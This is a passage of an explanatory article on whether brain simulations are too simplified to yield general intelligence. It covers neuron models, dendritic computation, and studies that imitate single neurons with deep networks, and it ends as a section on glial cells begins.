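# Criticisms of brain simulation as a route to general intelligence: simplified neurons, glial cells and molecular detail

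## What does a brain simulation compute, and what does it leave out?

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some activity or behaviour of a brain. Neuroscientists mostly build such models to study how circuits of brain cells work. Some researchers have also proposed them as a route to general intelligence, the broad human ability to learn and reason. The brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, so a computer that reproduces enough of its workings ought to produce intelligence too. Part of the appeal is that the builders would not need a theory of intelligence first. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for the idea, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that the builders would mainly need a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment.

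The simulated parts in brain models are usually much simpler than the cells they represent. Critics argue that this simplification leaves out some of what the brain computes with: the branching shape of neurons, the brain's other cells, its slower chemical signals and the molecular machinery inside each cell. They say that including these would raise the computing required by orders of magnitude, far beyond the estimates Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used to forecast human-level machines.

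### Cells and signals

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own, mostly as spikes (also called action potentials). A spike is a pulse of about 100 millivolts (mV) in the voltage across the neuron's membrane and lasts about a millisecond. It travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell.

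A neuron's receiving surface consists mostly of dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. According to the textbook chapter *Linear Cable Theory*, dendrites can make up 98% of a neuron's surface, and almost none of the synapses that excite a neuron are on the cell body. Ion channels, protein pores in the membrane, let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through. Many of these channels open or close depending on the membrane's voltage, and this produces the spike.

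Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in insulation that speeds up spikes, microglia act as immune cells, and astrocytes touch many synapses and signal through slow changes in calcium. Neuromodulators are chemical signals, such as noradrenaline, that change how neurons respond, often across many cells at once. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators known in 2008. Some of these chemicals drift well past the synapse that released them. In simulations cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons could detect a single release of dopamine up to 20 micrometres away.

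### From the artificial unit to the branching cell

The plainest neuron model in wide use is the unit of an artificial neural network:

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The unit multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, which represents the strength of a synapse. It adds up the results and a constant $b$, then passes the total through a fixed function $f$, such as one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit doesn't model spikes or time, so the same inputs give the same output regardless of what came before. The output $y$ is usually interpreted as an average firing rate. Sandberg and Bostrom call the link to biology somewhat tenuous, though fruitful.

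The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, which Naud and Gerstner trace to Louis Lapicque in 1907, adds time. It treats the membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the voltage, $u_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, $I$ the incoming current and $R$ the resistance of the membrane. The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage settles and equals $R$ times $C$, the membrane's capacity to hold charge. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage, but it does not describe the spike's shape. EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, justifies this by arguing that a given neuron's spikes all look roughly alike, so only the presence of a spike at a certain moment can carry information, not its shape.

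An example shows how few quantities the model needs to predict when a neuron spikes. Suppose the time constant is 20 ms, the threshold is 15 mV above rest, and a steady input begins that would eventually raise the voltage 20 mV above rest ($RI = 20$ mV). After $t$ milliseconds the voltage has risen by $20(1 - e^{-t/20})$ mV, which equals 15 when $e^{-t/20} = 1/4$. The neuron first spikes at $t = 20 \ln 4$, or about 28 ms. If each spike resets the voltage to rest and the input continues, the neuron spikes every 28 ms, about 36 times a second. With a 30 mV input, the first spike would come at 14 ms, and with a 16 mV input, at 55 ms. With a 15 mV input, the neuron would never spike, because the voltage would approach the threshold without reaching it.

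A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that most simulations built on a connectome still use leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. The map gives the number of synapses between two cells but not their exact strength, their delays or the cells' electrical properties, so modellers guess those values, take them from the literature or fit them.

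The LIF neuron has a threshold because its designer put one in. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations, fitted to measurements on the giant axon of the squid, in which the spike arises from the currents themselves:

$$C\frac{du}{dt} = -g_{Na}m^3h(u - E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(u - E_K) - g_L(u - E_L) + I(t)$$

The right-hand side contains a sodium current, a potassium current, a leak and the input. Each $g$ is a maximum conductance (how easily current flows), and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current reverses. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows the equation $dx/dt = \alpha_x(u)(1-x) - \beta_x(u)x$, where the opening rate $\alpha_x$ and closing rate $\beta_x$ depend on the voltage $u$. When an input raises the voltage, $m$ grows quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. More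 slowly, $h$ shuts off the sodium current and $n$ lets potassium out, so the voltage falls and stays below its resting level for a while. EPFL's *Hodgkin-Huxley Model* describes simulations in which a 1 ms pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre sets off a full spike but a pulse of 6.9 does not.

In this form the model still covers a single patch of membrane with one voltage. Like the LIF neuron, it is a point neuron, with no spatial extent and all inputs added up in one place. It has only two types of voltage-dependent channel, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom count at least 143 genes in the family that codes for such channels.

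A compartmental model gives the neuron a shape. It cuts the cell into pieces small enough that, as Dayan and Abbott explain in their textbook, the voltage hardly varies within each one. Then it solves an equation for every piece $j$:

$$C_j\frac{dV_j}{dt} = -I_{\text{leak},j} - I_{\text{chan},j} - I_{\text{syn},j} + \sum_i g_{ij}(V_i - V_j)$$

The first three terms are the leak, channel and synaptic currents of that piece, and the sum is the current that flows in from its neighbours. The effect of an input now depends on where on the cell it arrives and what else is happening on that branch. A branch with the right channels can respond nonlinearly to its inputs before anything reaches the cell body, which neuroscientists call dendritic computation. *A model-based prediction of the calcium responses in the striatal synaptic spines* models one neuron as 156 compartments, and the review *Neuromorphic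 algorithms for brain implants* puts the number for large dendritic trees at over 1,000. Even with this much detail, a standard compartmental model leaves out glia, chemicals diffusing between cells, gene expression and the growth of new synapses, unless somebody adds them.

More detailed neuron models require far more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce Eugene Izhikevich's estimates that simulating the cell body alone in real time takes about 5,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for an integrate-and-fire neuron and 1.2 million for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. If every compartment requires as much computation as one Hodgkin–Huxley cell, a neuron with 1,000 compartments needs 1.2 billion FLOP/s.

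### What could move the 28 milliseconds

In a living cell, neither the 20 ms nor the 20 mV would stay constant, because both are proportional to the membrane resistance $R$, which falls whenever channels open. A 10% fall in $R$ reduces them to 18 ms and 18 mV and delays the first spike to about 32 ms. A 25% fall reduces the 20 mV to exactly 15 mV, and the cell never spikes. Activity at other synapses can lower the resistance, and so can a neuromodulator that acts on the channels.

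A recent spike also changes how a neuron responds to the same input. EPFL's simulations of the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron show a lower resistance and a lower voltage just after a spike, and a second pulse of the same strength fails to trigger another for at least 15 ms. The same model has no single current at which firing begins, because an abrupt input can set off a spike where a gradual one of the same final size would not. *Spike frequency adaptation* describes how, in many neurons, repeated firing builds up a potassium current that slows further firing. In *Interspike Interval Correlations, Memory, Adaptation, and Refractoriness in a Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Model*, Chacron, Pakdaman and Longtin study a variant of the leaky integrate-and-fire model in which the threshold depends on earlier firing. The example also fed its current straight into the cell body, where real neurons have almost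 no excitatory synapses. The same current on a distant branch would normally reach the cell body later and weaker, though active channels along the way might boost it.

This is a smaller problem for simple models than the length of the list suggests. A modeller can add a drifting threshold or an adaptation current to a LIF neuron with one extra variable. Izhikevich's 2003 model has two variables and needs 13 operations per millisecond, about a ninetieth of the Hodgkin–Huxley figure. In the comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reprint, it shows 21 biological features of firing, while Hodgkin–Huxley shows 19. Location within the cell is a harder problem, because a point neuron has no spatial structure.

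### Simulation and emulation

How much of this matters depends partly on what the model is meant to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. Suppose that a brain's state changes by a rule $f$ and produces behaviour by a rule $g$. A model with rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It also emulates the brain if $F$ is the same as $f$ apart from a relabelling of the states. No model could strictly meet even the standard for simulation, because a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny errors grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay below the brain's own noise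 and the model to develop in a way that the brain itself might have.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, however, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

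Zanichelli and colleagues also list minimum properties for an emulation, including an accurate connectome, neurons divided into compartments, and several interacting neuromodulator systems. Networks of LIF neurons don't meet these requirements, however well they behave. But the list only defines the word "emulation" and doesn't show that a brain model without compartments would go wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details are necessary is an unresolved and strictly empirical question.

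### The criticism as an argument

The charge that brain simulations are too simple runs together several claims that call for different evidence. With X standing for any piece of omitted biology, they are:

- Omission: simple neuron models leave out X.
- Contribution: X contributes to what the brain computes.
- No shortcut: no cheap summary of X would serve in its place.
- Conclusion: a simulation that works will need far more computing than the simple models suggest.

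Anyone can see what a simulation leaves out by reading its equations, and nobody seriously disputes it. Finding out whether an omitted part contributes to the brain's computation takes experiments. That contribution is easy to overstate, because the brain depends on many things that take no part in its computing. For example, a neuron stops firing without oxygen, but a simulation can assume the oxygen is there. If glia only regulated the local supply of energy and oxygen, which Sandberg and Bostrom mention as one possible role, a model could leave them out and lose little.

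Most of the dispute concerns the no-shortcut premise. It does not follow from the other two, as sodium and potassium channels show. LIF neurons omit these channels, but real neurons could not spike without them, so they clearly contribute. Yet Izhikevich's two equations can replace them with about one per cent of the computation needed to model the channels, at least when the pattern of spikes is what matters. A critic has to show that dendrites, astrocytes or proteins cannot be replaced in the same way.

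A process that a brain simulation must include may still require little computation, because the amount depends on how many parts the process has and how often they need updating. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body's chemistry involves about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer. A simulation would have to include some of that chemistry, but this would take little computation compared with simulating neurons, which need updating every fraction of a millisecond.

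### Scale separation

Whether a model can summarise small-scale detail with little computation depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that one can predict large-scale behaviour without tracking that detail. NECSI's *separation of scales* gives the example of the Earth, which an astronomer can treat as a single point when working out its orbit. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of computers, where one can follow the logic without following the electric currents underneath. Their counterexample is turbulent fluids, where a modeller can't leave out the small eddies because they keep affecting the large ones. Hillerbrand (2015), in *Explanation Via Micro-reduction*, argues that a small-scale description can yield quantitative predictions of large-scale quantities only in models that have this separation.

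Neuroscience has at least one good case of a model that works without molecular detail. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced the spike with a purely mathematical description of the currents, and *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that their papers never mentioned ion channels. They could predict the voltage in one large axon without knowing what structure let the ions through. Their result leaves open whether an animal's behaviour can likewise be predicted without modelling the membranes of its dendrites.

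Sandberg and Bostrom list scale separation among the assumptions of whole brain emulation, meaning that there is a cut-off below which a simulation can leave out biological detail. They accept that the project would be infeasible without a suitable cut-off. They think one might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or between modelling single molecules and modelling only their concentrations. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants placed the necessary detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Two thought protein complexes might be needed, at least at first. People sympathetic to the project were therefore already allowing for much of the biology that its critics say it ignores.

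Some evidence limits how high the cut-off can be. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, which is evidence against models that track only the average activity of large groups. The finding is compatible with point neurons, because a single neuron can affect behavior even if its internal detail doesn't matter, just as a single flipped bit can change what a computer does even though a programmer can ignore the electrons.

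Others deny that the brain has a cut-off below which detail stops mattering. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises work from the same year by Milinkovic and Aru, who call biological computation "scale-inseparable" because processes from ion channels up to whole-brain activity and metabolism are densely coupled, unlike the separate layers of a digital computer. Their subject is consciousness, and coupling alone does not show that computation has no cut-off, since two levels can interact constantly through a few quantities that a model could track. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) raises a related doubt. If the brain is an analog computer that uses continuous physical quantities, there may be no clear line between its algorithm and its hardware. A modeller could not then assume in advance that a given physical detail belongs only to the hardware.

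The strength of the criticism depends on how much detail a simulation needs. If point neurons are enough, the criticism fails. If the simulation must model each neuron's compartments, it needs at least a thousand times as much computation per neuron as a Hodgkin–Huxley model, and if it must model proteins, it needs much more.

### Copying a brain and obtaining intelligence

The level of detail needed also depends on the simulation's purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that reproduces a particular individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. Copying an individual requires preserving whatever stores those memories, but general intelligence only requires a system that learns and reasons well, even if it matches no human brain. Such a system can replace a biological mechanism with one that works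 on a different principle, just as a computer emulator can run a calculation directly on the host computer's processor instead of reproducing every step the original machine took.

Simplifying the model creates a problem for anyone who chose brain simulation to avoid needing a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that modelling the brain closer to the level of molecules takes more computing power, while modelling it closer to the level of whole brain functions takes more understanding. A faithful copy can include a mechanism whose purpose nobody knows. To replace that mechanism with one that needs less computation, the builders must know what it does, or at least have a test that would show when the replacement has failed.

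## Can one biological neuron do the work of a network of artificial ones?

A point neuron has no branches, so it cannot treat an input differently according to where on the cell it arrives. Some neuroscientists think this is a very large omission. In July 2026 the Hebrew University of Jerusalem said that a single human cortical neuron has the computational capabilities of a deep neural network, which has many layers of artificial units. The claim appears in AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a press release about a study discussed below. Nearly all the evidence for such claims concerns pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. They have short basal dendrites around the cell body and a long apical dendrite that ends in a tuft of branches.

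### How a branch adds up its inputs

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts on two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors let current in as soon as glutamate binds, for a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors need glutamate too, but at the resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks their pore, and it leaves only if the voltage nearby has already risen. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard equation for the share of the NMDA conductance that is free of this block:

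$$G(V) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{[\mathrm{Mg}^{2+}]}{3.57}\,e^{-0.077V}}$$

Here $V$ is the local voltage in millivolts and $[\mathrm{Mg}^{2+}]$ is the magnesium concentration, which they set to 1 millimolar. The unblocked share is about 1% at −75 mV, 14% at −40 mV and 43% at −20 mV. The current also depends on how far the voltage is from about 0 mV, where the flow reverses. Between −75 and −40 mV that distance falls by almost half, but the unblocked share rises nearly thirteenfold, so the current grows about sevenfold. The extra current raises the voltage, which unblocks more receptors and lets in more current. Once this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, the branch produces an NMDA spike.

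A single synapse is usually too weak to trigger a dendritic spike. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) write in *Local processors* that inputs arriving within micrometres and milliseconds of each other can trigger one, while inputs far apart in space and time mostly just add up. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues activated more and more synapses along one branch of a simulated human neuron. The response grew less than proportionally until about 35 synapses were active, then rose steeply.

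An NMDA spike spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch at full strength but lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. It is weaker by the time it reaches the cell body, where it can keep the neuron closer to its firing threshold for much longer than an ordinary input would. Several NMDA spikes together can trigger a calcium spike in the apical dendrite, and this larger event can make the cell body fire a burst. Dendrites also produce brief, local sodium spikes.

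When the cell body fires, the spike also travels back up into the dendrites. If it meets new input in the apical tuft, it can help set off a calcium spike there. Hu and colleagues point out that basal dendrites mainly receive sensory signals, and apical dendrites mainly feedback from other brain areas. A burst from a pyramidal cell could therefore indicate that a sensory signal and contextual feedback have arrived together.

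### XOR in a single branch

The exclusive-or function, or XOR, is the usual test of whether a neuron can do more than a simple artificial unit. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If a unit gives its inputs the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and fires when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$, each row of the table sets a condition on the weights.

| Input A | Input B | XOR output | Condition for a threshold unit | Branch with a rise-and-fall response |
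|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 \le \theta$ | no input, no spike |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_A > \theta$ | moderate input, spike |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_B > \theta$ | moderate input, spike |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_A + w_B \le \theta$ | strong input, little or no spike |

No weights can meet all four conditions. The two middle rows imply that $w_A + w_B$ is greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, the sum is also greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the last row. The unit fails because its response never falls as its weighted input grows. A branch whose response rises and then falls doesn't have this problem.

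Albert Gidon and colleagues found such a response in 2020 in recordings from the dendrites of pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of human cortex. These dendrites produced a calcium spike that was largest when the input barely reached threshold and shrank as the input grew. Li and colleagues describe the effect by multiplying the calcium current by $e^{-(v+36)/11.7}$, where $v$ is the dendrite's voltage in millivolts when the spike begins. The current has its full size at the threshold of −36 mV and falls to 43% of that at −26 mV and 18% at −16 mV.

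Gidon's group measured the shrinking spike in living tissue but demonstrated XOR only in a compartmental model fitted to the recordings. Li and colleagues have since tested how robust the XOR behaviour is, using models of three human neurons with two groups of synapses as the inputs. When the synapses fired at random, independent times, either group alone made the model neuron fire, while both together held the voltage so high that spiking stopped. This pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of every 20 runs, but it failed completely when all the synapses fired at the same instant. Li and colleagues say that experiments on real neurons still have to confirm the mechanism.

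Their results also suggest that the cell would make a poor logic gate. In one simulation, the cell spiked when 140 synapses fired 10 times a second but went silent when the same 140 fired 40 times a second. So increasing the activity of one input can have the same effect as switching on a second.

Even a reliable XOR would be weak evidence that brain simulations need much more computing. Three threshold units can compute it. One detects "at least one input", another detects "both inputs", and a third subtracts the second result from the first. A single point neuron can also compute it if the modeller gives it a response that rises and then falls. The XOR result shows that the common simplification that output never falls as input grows is wrong for some human dendrites, but correcting it takes a few extra operations.

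### The neuron as a two-layer network

A neuron has many branches, and if each responds nonlinearly to its own inputs, the cell as a whole resembles a small network:

$$y = g\left(\sum_j a_j\, s\left(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\right)\right)$$

The inner sum adds up the inputs $x_i$ that reach branch $j$, each multiplied by its synaptic weight $w_{ij}$, and $s$ is the branch's S-shaped response. The cell body then sums the branch outputs, each multiplied by a weight $a_j$, and applies its own function $g$. In artificial network terms, the branches are a hidden layer and the cell body is the output.

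Suppose each active synapse contributes 1 unit, and a branch with at least four active synapses produces a dendritic spike that adds another 10. Eight active synapses then give a total of 8 if each is on a different branch, but 28 if they are grouped onto two branches, four on each. A point neuron with equal weights gets 8 in both cases.

Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel tested the two-layer description in 2003 on a detailed compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They treated the model's several dozen thin end branches as the hidden units, and the simple formula predicted the detailed model's firing rate well. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* has since extended the approach from pyramidal neurons to basket cells, which inhibit their neighbours.

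A few dozen hidden units would be a modest addition to a point neuron. But the two-layer formula predicts a firing rate, which is an average over time. It was not built to predict when each spike occurs from the input to thousands of synapses.

### Seven layers for one cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to predict a simulated neuron's output from its input, millisecond by millisecond. They used an existing compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of rat cortex, with AMPA, NMDA and inhibitory synapses all over its dendrites and 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. To generate the data, they drove the model with random input spikes whose rates drifted up and down, and recorded the voltage and spikes at its cell body.

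The best fit came from a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters to a sliding window of recent input. It had seven layers of 128 channels each, or 896 channels in all. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, and its spike predictions had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

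The researchers repeated the exercise on simpler targets:

| Simulated target | Network that fitted it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | one hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | one hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 neuron with NMDA receptors | seven layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

Most of the depth therefore came from the NMDA receptors. Without them, the fitted network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, even though the neuron model could still produce calcium spikes there. Some complexity remained without NMDA receptors, because the one-unit network that matched the integrate-and-fire neuron still could not match the layer 5 neuron. A network with only four hidden units was enough to match a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, so a branch on its own is fairly simple.

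A model that predicts a neuron's spikes with an AUC of 0.99 can still produce more false spikes than real ones. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If the model wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of those silent milliseconds, it produces about two false spikes for every real one. Many of these may be real spikes predicted a few milliseconds early or late, which might be harmless, depending on how precisely the rest of the brain uses spike timing.

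The target was also a simulation. The study shows how hard it is to imitate one detailed model under random input, and the estimate leaves out any process missing from that model. The synapses kept fixed strengths, so the fitted network doesn't reproduce how the cell changes when it learns.

Beniaguev and colleagues report that their seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model it replaced. They suggest using such networks to speed up large brain simulations, although people often cite their study as evidence that brain simulation is harder than it looks.

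### A much smaller imitation

Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound, because they tried only two families of design and a smaller network might do as well. Their test on the integrate-and-fire neuron shows how far a fitted network can overstate the complexity of its target. That neuron is fully described by 100 synaptic weights and a handful of constants, but the network that matched it had 8,000 input weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each of the previous 80 milliseconds. The network needed the extra weights because it doesn't store the neuron's decaying running total and has to recalculate it from the raw input at every step.

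Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated a biological neuron with a model called the ELM neuron. Its memory is a set of internal variables that decay at different learned speeds. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer updates these variables using their old values and the current inputs. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses in groups, much as a dendritic branch would.

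They trained these models on the data that Beniaguev's group had released, and counted the parameters (adjustable numbers) each design needed to reach an AUC of about 0.991:

| Model | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 |

The data had 1,278 input channels, so Branch-ELM needs about six parameters per input, compared with nearly 8,000 for the convolutional network and one for a plain artificial unit.

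This greatly weakens the argument from network size, but it doesn't show that a LIF neuron is adequate. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions needed between 10 and 20 memory variables, whereas a LIF neuron has one. Accuracy dropped significantly when they removed the hidden layer that combines the inputs nonlinearly. Reproducing a detailed layer 5 model to the millisecond therefore requires some version of its dendritic computation, though that version can be far smaller than either the compartmental model or a seven-layer network.

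### Dendrites under lifelike input

Much of the laboratory evidence for nonlinear dendrites comes from brain slices, where experimenters activate a few synapses on an otherwise quiet cell. In a living brain, thousands of synapses are active in constantly changing patterns. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, studied how much the nonlinearity matters under those conditions. They adjusted the input to a compartmental model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron from mouse visual cortex until its dendritic activity resembled recordings from live mice. The model received more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, and synapses that tended to fire together were placed close together, which makes dendritic spikes more likely.

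A simple formula, which adds all the inputs linearly and then applies one nonlinear function to the total, explained about 90% of the variance in the cell body's voltage. Splitting the dendrites into 23 nonlinear subunits raised this only to 91.5%. The linear part of the formula explained at least 80% under every input pattern the researchers tried. For a small neuron from the cerebellum, a single linear stage explained 95%. For a hippocampal pyramidal neuron, the single-stage formula explained more than 90%, and a version with five subunits in two layers explained more than 95%.

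Slice-style tests could even be misleading. When Ujfalussy and colleagues varied the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors in their model, the different versions responded very differently to a short burst of input to neighbouring synapses, but almost identically to lifelike input.

The single-stage formula is close to a point neuron, since it adds everything up in one place, but the active channels in the dendrites still affect its terms. When the researchers removed these channels from the model, the excitatory inputs became smaller and briefer, though the formula fitted slightly better, at 95%. For this purpose, a modeller can therefore summarise most of the channels' contribution by adjusting the strength and duration of each input.

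These findings conflict less with those of Beniaguev's group than they seem to. For their main analysis, Ujfalussy and colleagues switched off the spikes at the cell body and predicted only the smoother voltage that remained. The extra subunits mainly improved predictions of large rises in voltage, which are the most likely to cause spikes. A formula that misses some of these rises could explain 90% of the variance and still get many spike times wrong. Ujfalussy's group also found that sending each input through two parallel channels, one fast and one slow, improved predictions more than going from one subunit to 23. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* develops this idea and argues that most earlier descriptions wrongly gave each input a single path to the output.

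Recordings from behaving animals should eventually show how independently the branches act. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019), in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, imaged calcium in the motor cortex of mice that were making decisions based on touch. Most calcium events in the dendrites coincided with events across the whole cell, which favours the simpler view, but signals related to the task differed between branches and clustered within a branch over about 10 micrometres. The review *The dendritic engram* reports that most imaging studies find activity in dendrites and cell bodies highly correlated during behaviour. That correlation is hard to interpret, because a spike that starts at the cell body and runs back into the dendrites raises calcium there too. Kerlin's microscope took 15 images a second, which is too slow to show whether activity began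 in the dendrites or the cell body.

### Human and rat neurons compared

If dendrites do much of the brain's computing, neurons with larger dendrites might compute more. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons and 5.5 millimetres for rodent ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the human cells also have more complex dendritic trees than rat cells do.

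Aizenbud and colleagues, who include Beniaguev, Segev and London, tried to turn the comparison into a single score. They built models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from several layers of cortex and ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each with random input. The input rates were chosen so that every cell fired about once a second. This time they kept the imitating network fixed, at three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it did on each cell. Their Functional Complexity Index is

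$$\mathrm{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\left(1000\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})\right)}{2}$$

so a cell scores 0 if the network reaches an AUC of 0.999 and 1 if it manages only 0.9. Human cells averaged 0.3803 and rat cells 0.2244, a ratio of about 1.7. The rat's most complex cells were in layer 5, whereas the human ones were in layers 2 and 3, which are unusually thick in people.

Both cell shape and synapses contributed to the gap between human and rat neurons. Total dendrite surface area alone accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the gap narrowed but remained statistically significant. Human-type synapses, which have more NMDA receptors and a steeper response to voltage, raised the scores of both rat-shaped and human-shaped cells.

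The index is a logarithm whose zero point the researchers chose, so the ratio of 1.7 does not mean that a human neuron does 1.7 times as much computing. The average scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the network's shortfall from a perfect score is about twice as large for the human cells. If the zero point were an AUC of 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the same data would give a ratio of 1.2.

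The absolute numbers are also less dramatic than the press coverage. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the group's data release, shows that the three-layer networks reached an AUC above 0.992 on every human cell, slightly better than the 0.9911 that Beniaguev's group had accepted as a good match with seven layers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer models have simpler dendrites, with no active channels apart from the NMDA receptors. Aizenbud and colleagues say that well-tested models of the other channels in human dendrites are still rare. Including those channels could raise the human cells' complexity scores.

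Size may also affect the score through the number of inputs. The models have one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so a cell with twice the dendrite length has twice as many inputs. A fixed network then has to process more inputs, even if the cell does nothing more complex with each one.

The press release goes well beyond this evidence. It compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", though rats were the only other species in the study. It also mentions distinguishing cats from dogs as the sort of computation a single neuron can perform, but the simulated cells received random spikes and had no task to solve.

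### Being hard to imitate and being useful

A system such as a double pendulum can be hard for a neural network to predict without computing anything useful. The depth of a network fitted to a cell's response, or its error at a fixed depth, measures how complex the response is relative to that kind of network, but doesn't show that the brain uses that complexity.

A neuron also differs from the deep network that imitates it in how much of it can learn. Engineers can train every layer of a deep network for a new task. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that in their account of the neuron, only the input layer, which stands for the synapses, can learn, while the cell's physical make-up fixes the other layers. A neuron that takes seven layers to imitate therefore may not be able to learn everything a seven-layer network can. They proposed testing this by training a simulated neuron to recognise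 handwritten digits.

In a related test, *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) trained the synapses of a detailed layer 5 model to sort up to 2,000 input patterns into two classes. It used the learning rule for a perceptron, which is a single artificial threshold unit. The detailed neuron did about as well as an ordinary perceptron, which shows that a complicated response does not automatically make a neuron better at a task. However, the rule was designed for units without branches, and one that made better use of the dendrites might improve the neuron's performance.

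Engineers can also test whether dendrites are useful by building similar features into artificial networks. Spieler and colleagues tried their ELM neuron on benchmarks that require combining information across long sequences. It beat the classic Transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. It also scored over 70% on a task with sequences of about 16,000 steps that many Transformers fail to learn.

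Hu and colleagues reviewed AI systems with dendrite-like features in October 2026 and found mixed results. Some vision systems with dendrite-like units match standard ones at classifying motion with about 90% less training data. Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a design in which simulated branches predict the next input, is competitive at detecting anomalies but does worse on text and images. Conventional networks of point-like units still perform better on large vision and language benchmarks, although they use a lot of power and data. Hu and colleagues add that systematic comparisons are scarce.

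This record is better evidence about general intelligence than about copying a brain. An engineer who leaves out dendrites can add more simple units and set what each one does through training. Someone simulating a particular brain has much less freedom, because its connectome fixes which cells connect. If the real cells used their branches to distinguish input patterns, point neurons wired in the same way could give the wrong answer, and the modeller would have to put the missing step back into each cell.

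## Do glial cells process information?

Many experiments now show that glia, which brain simulations usually leave out, affect behaviour. To say that glia carry information that neurons don't is a stronger claim, and to say that a simulation would have to model glia cell by cell is stronger still.

### What glia do and how many there are

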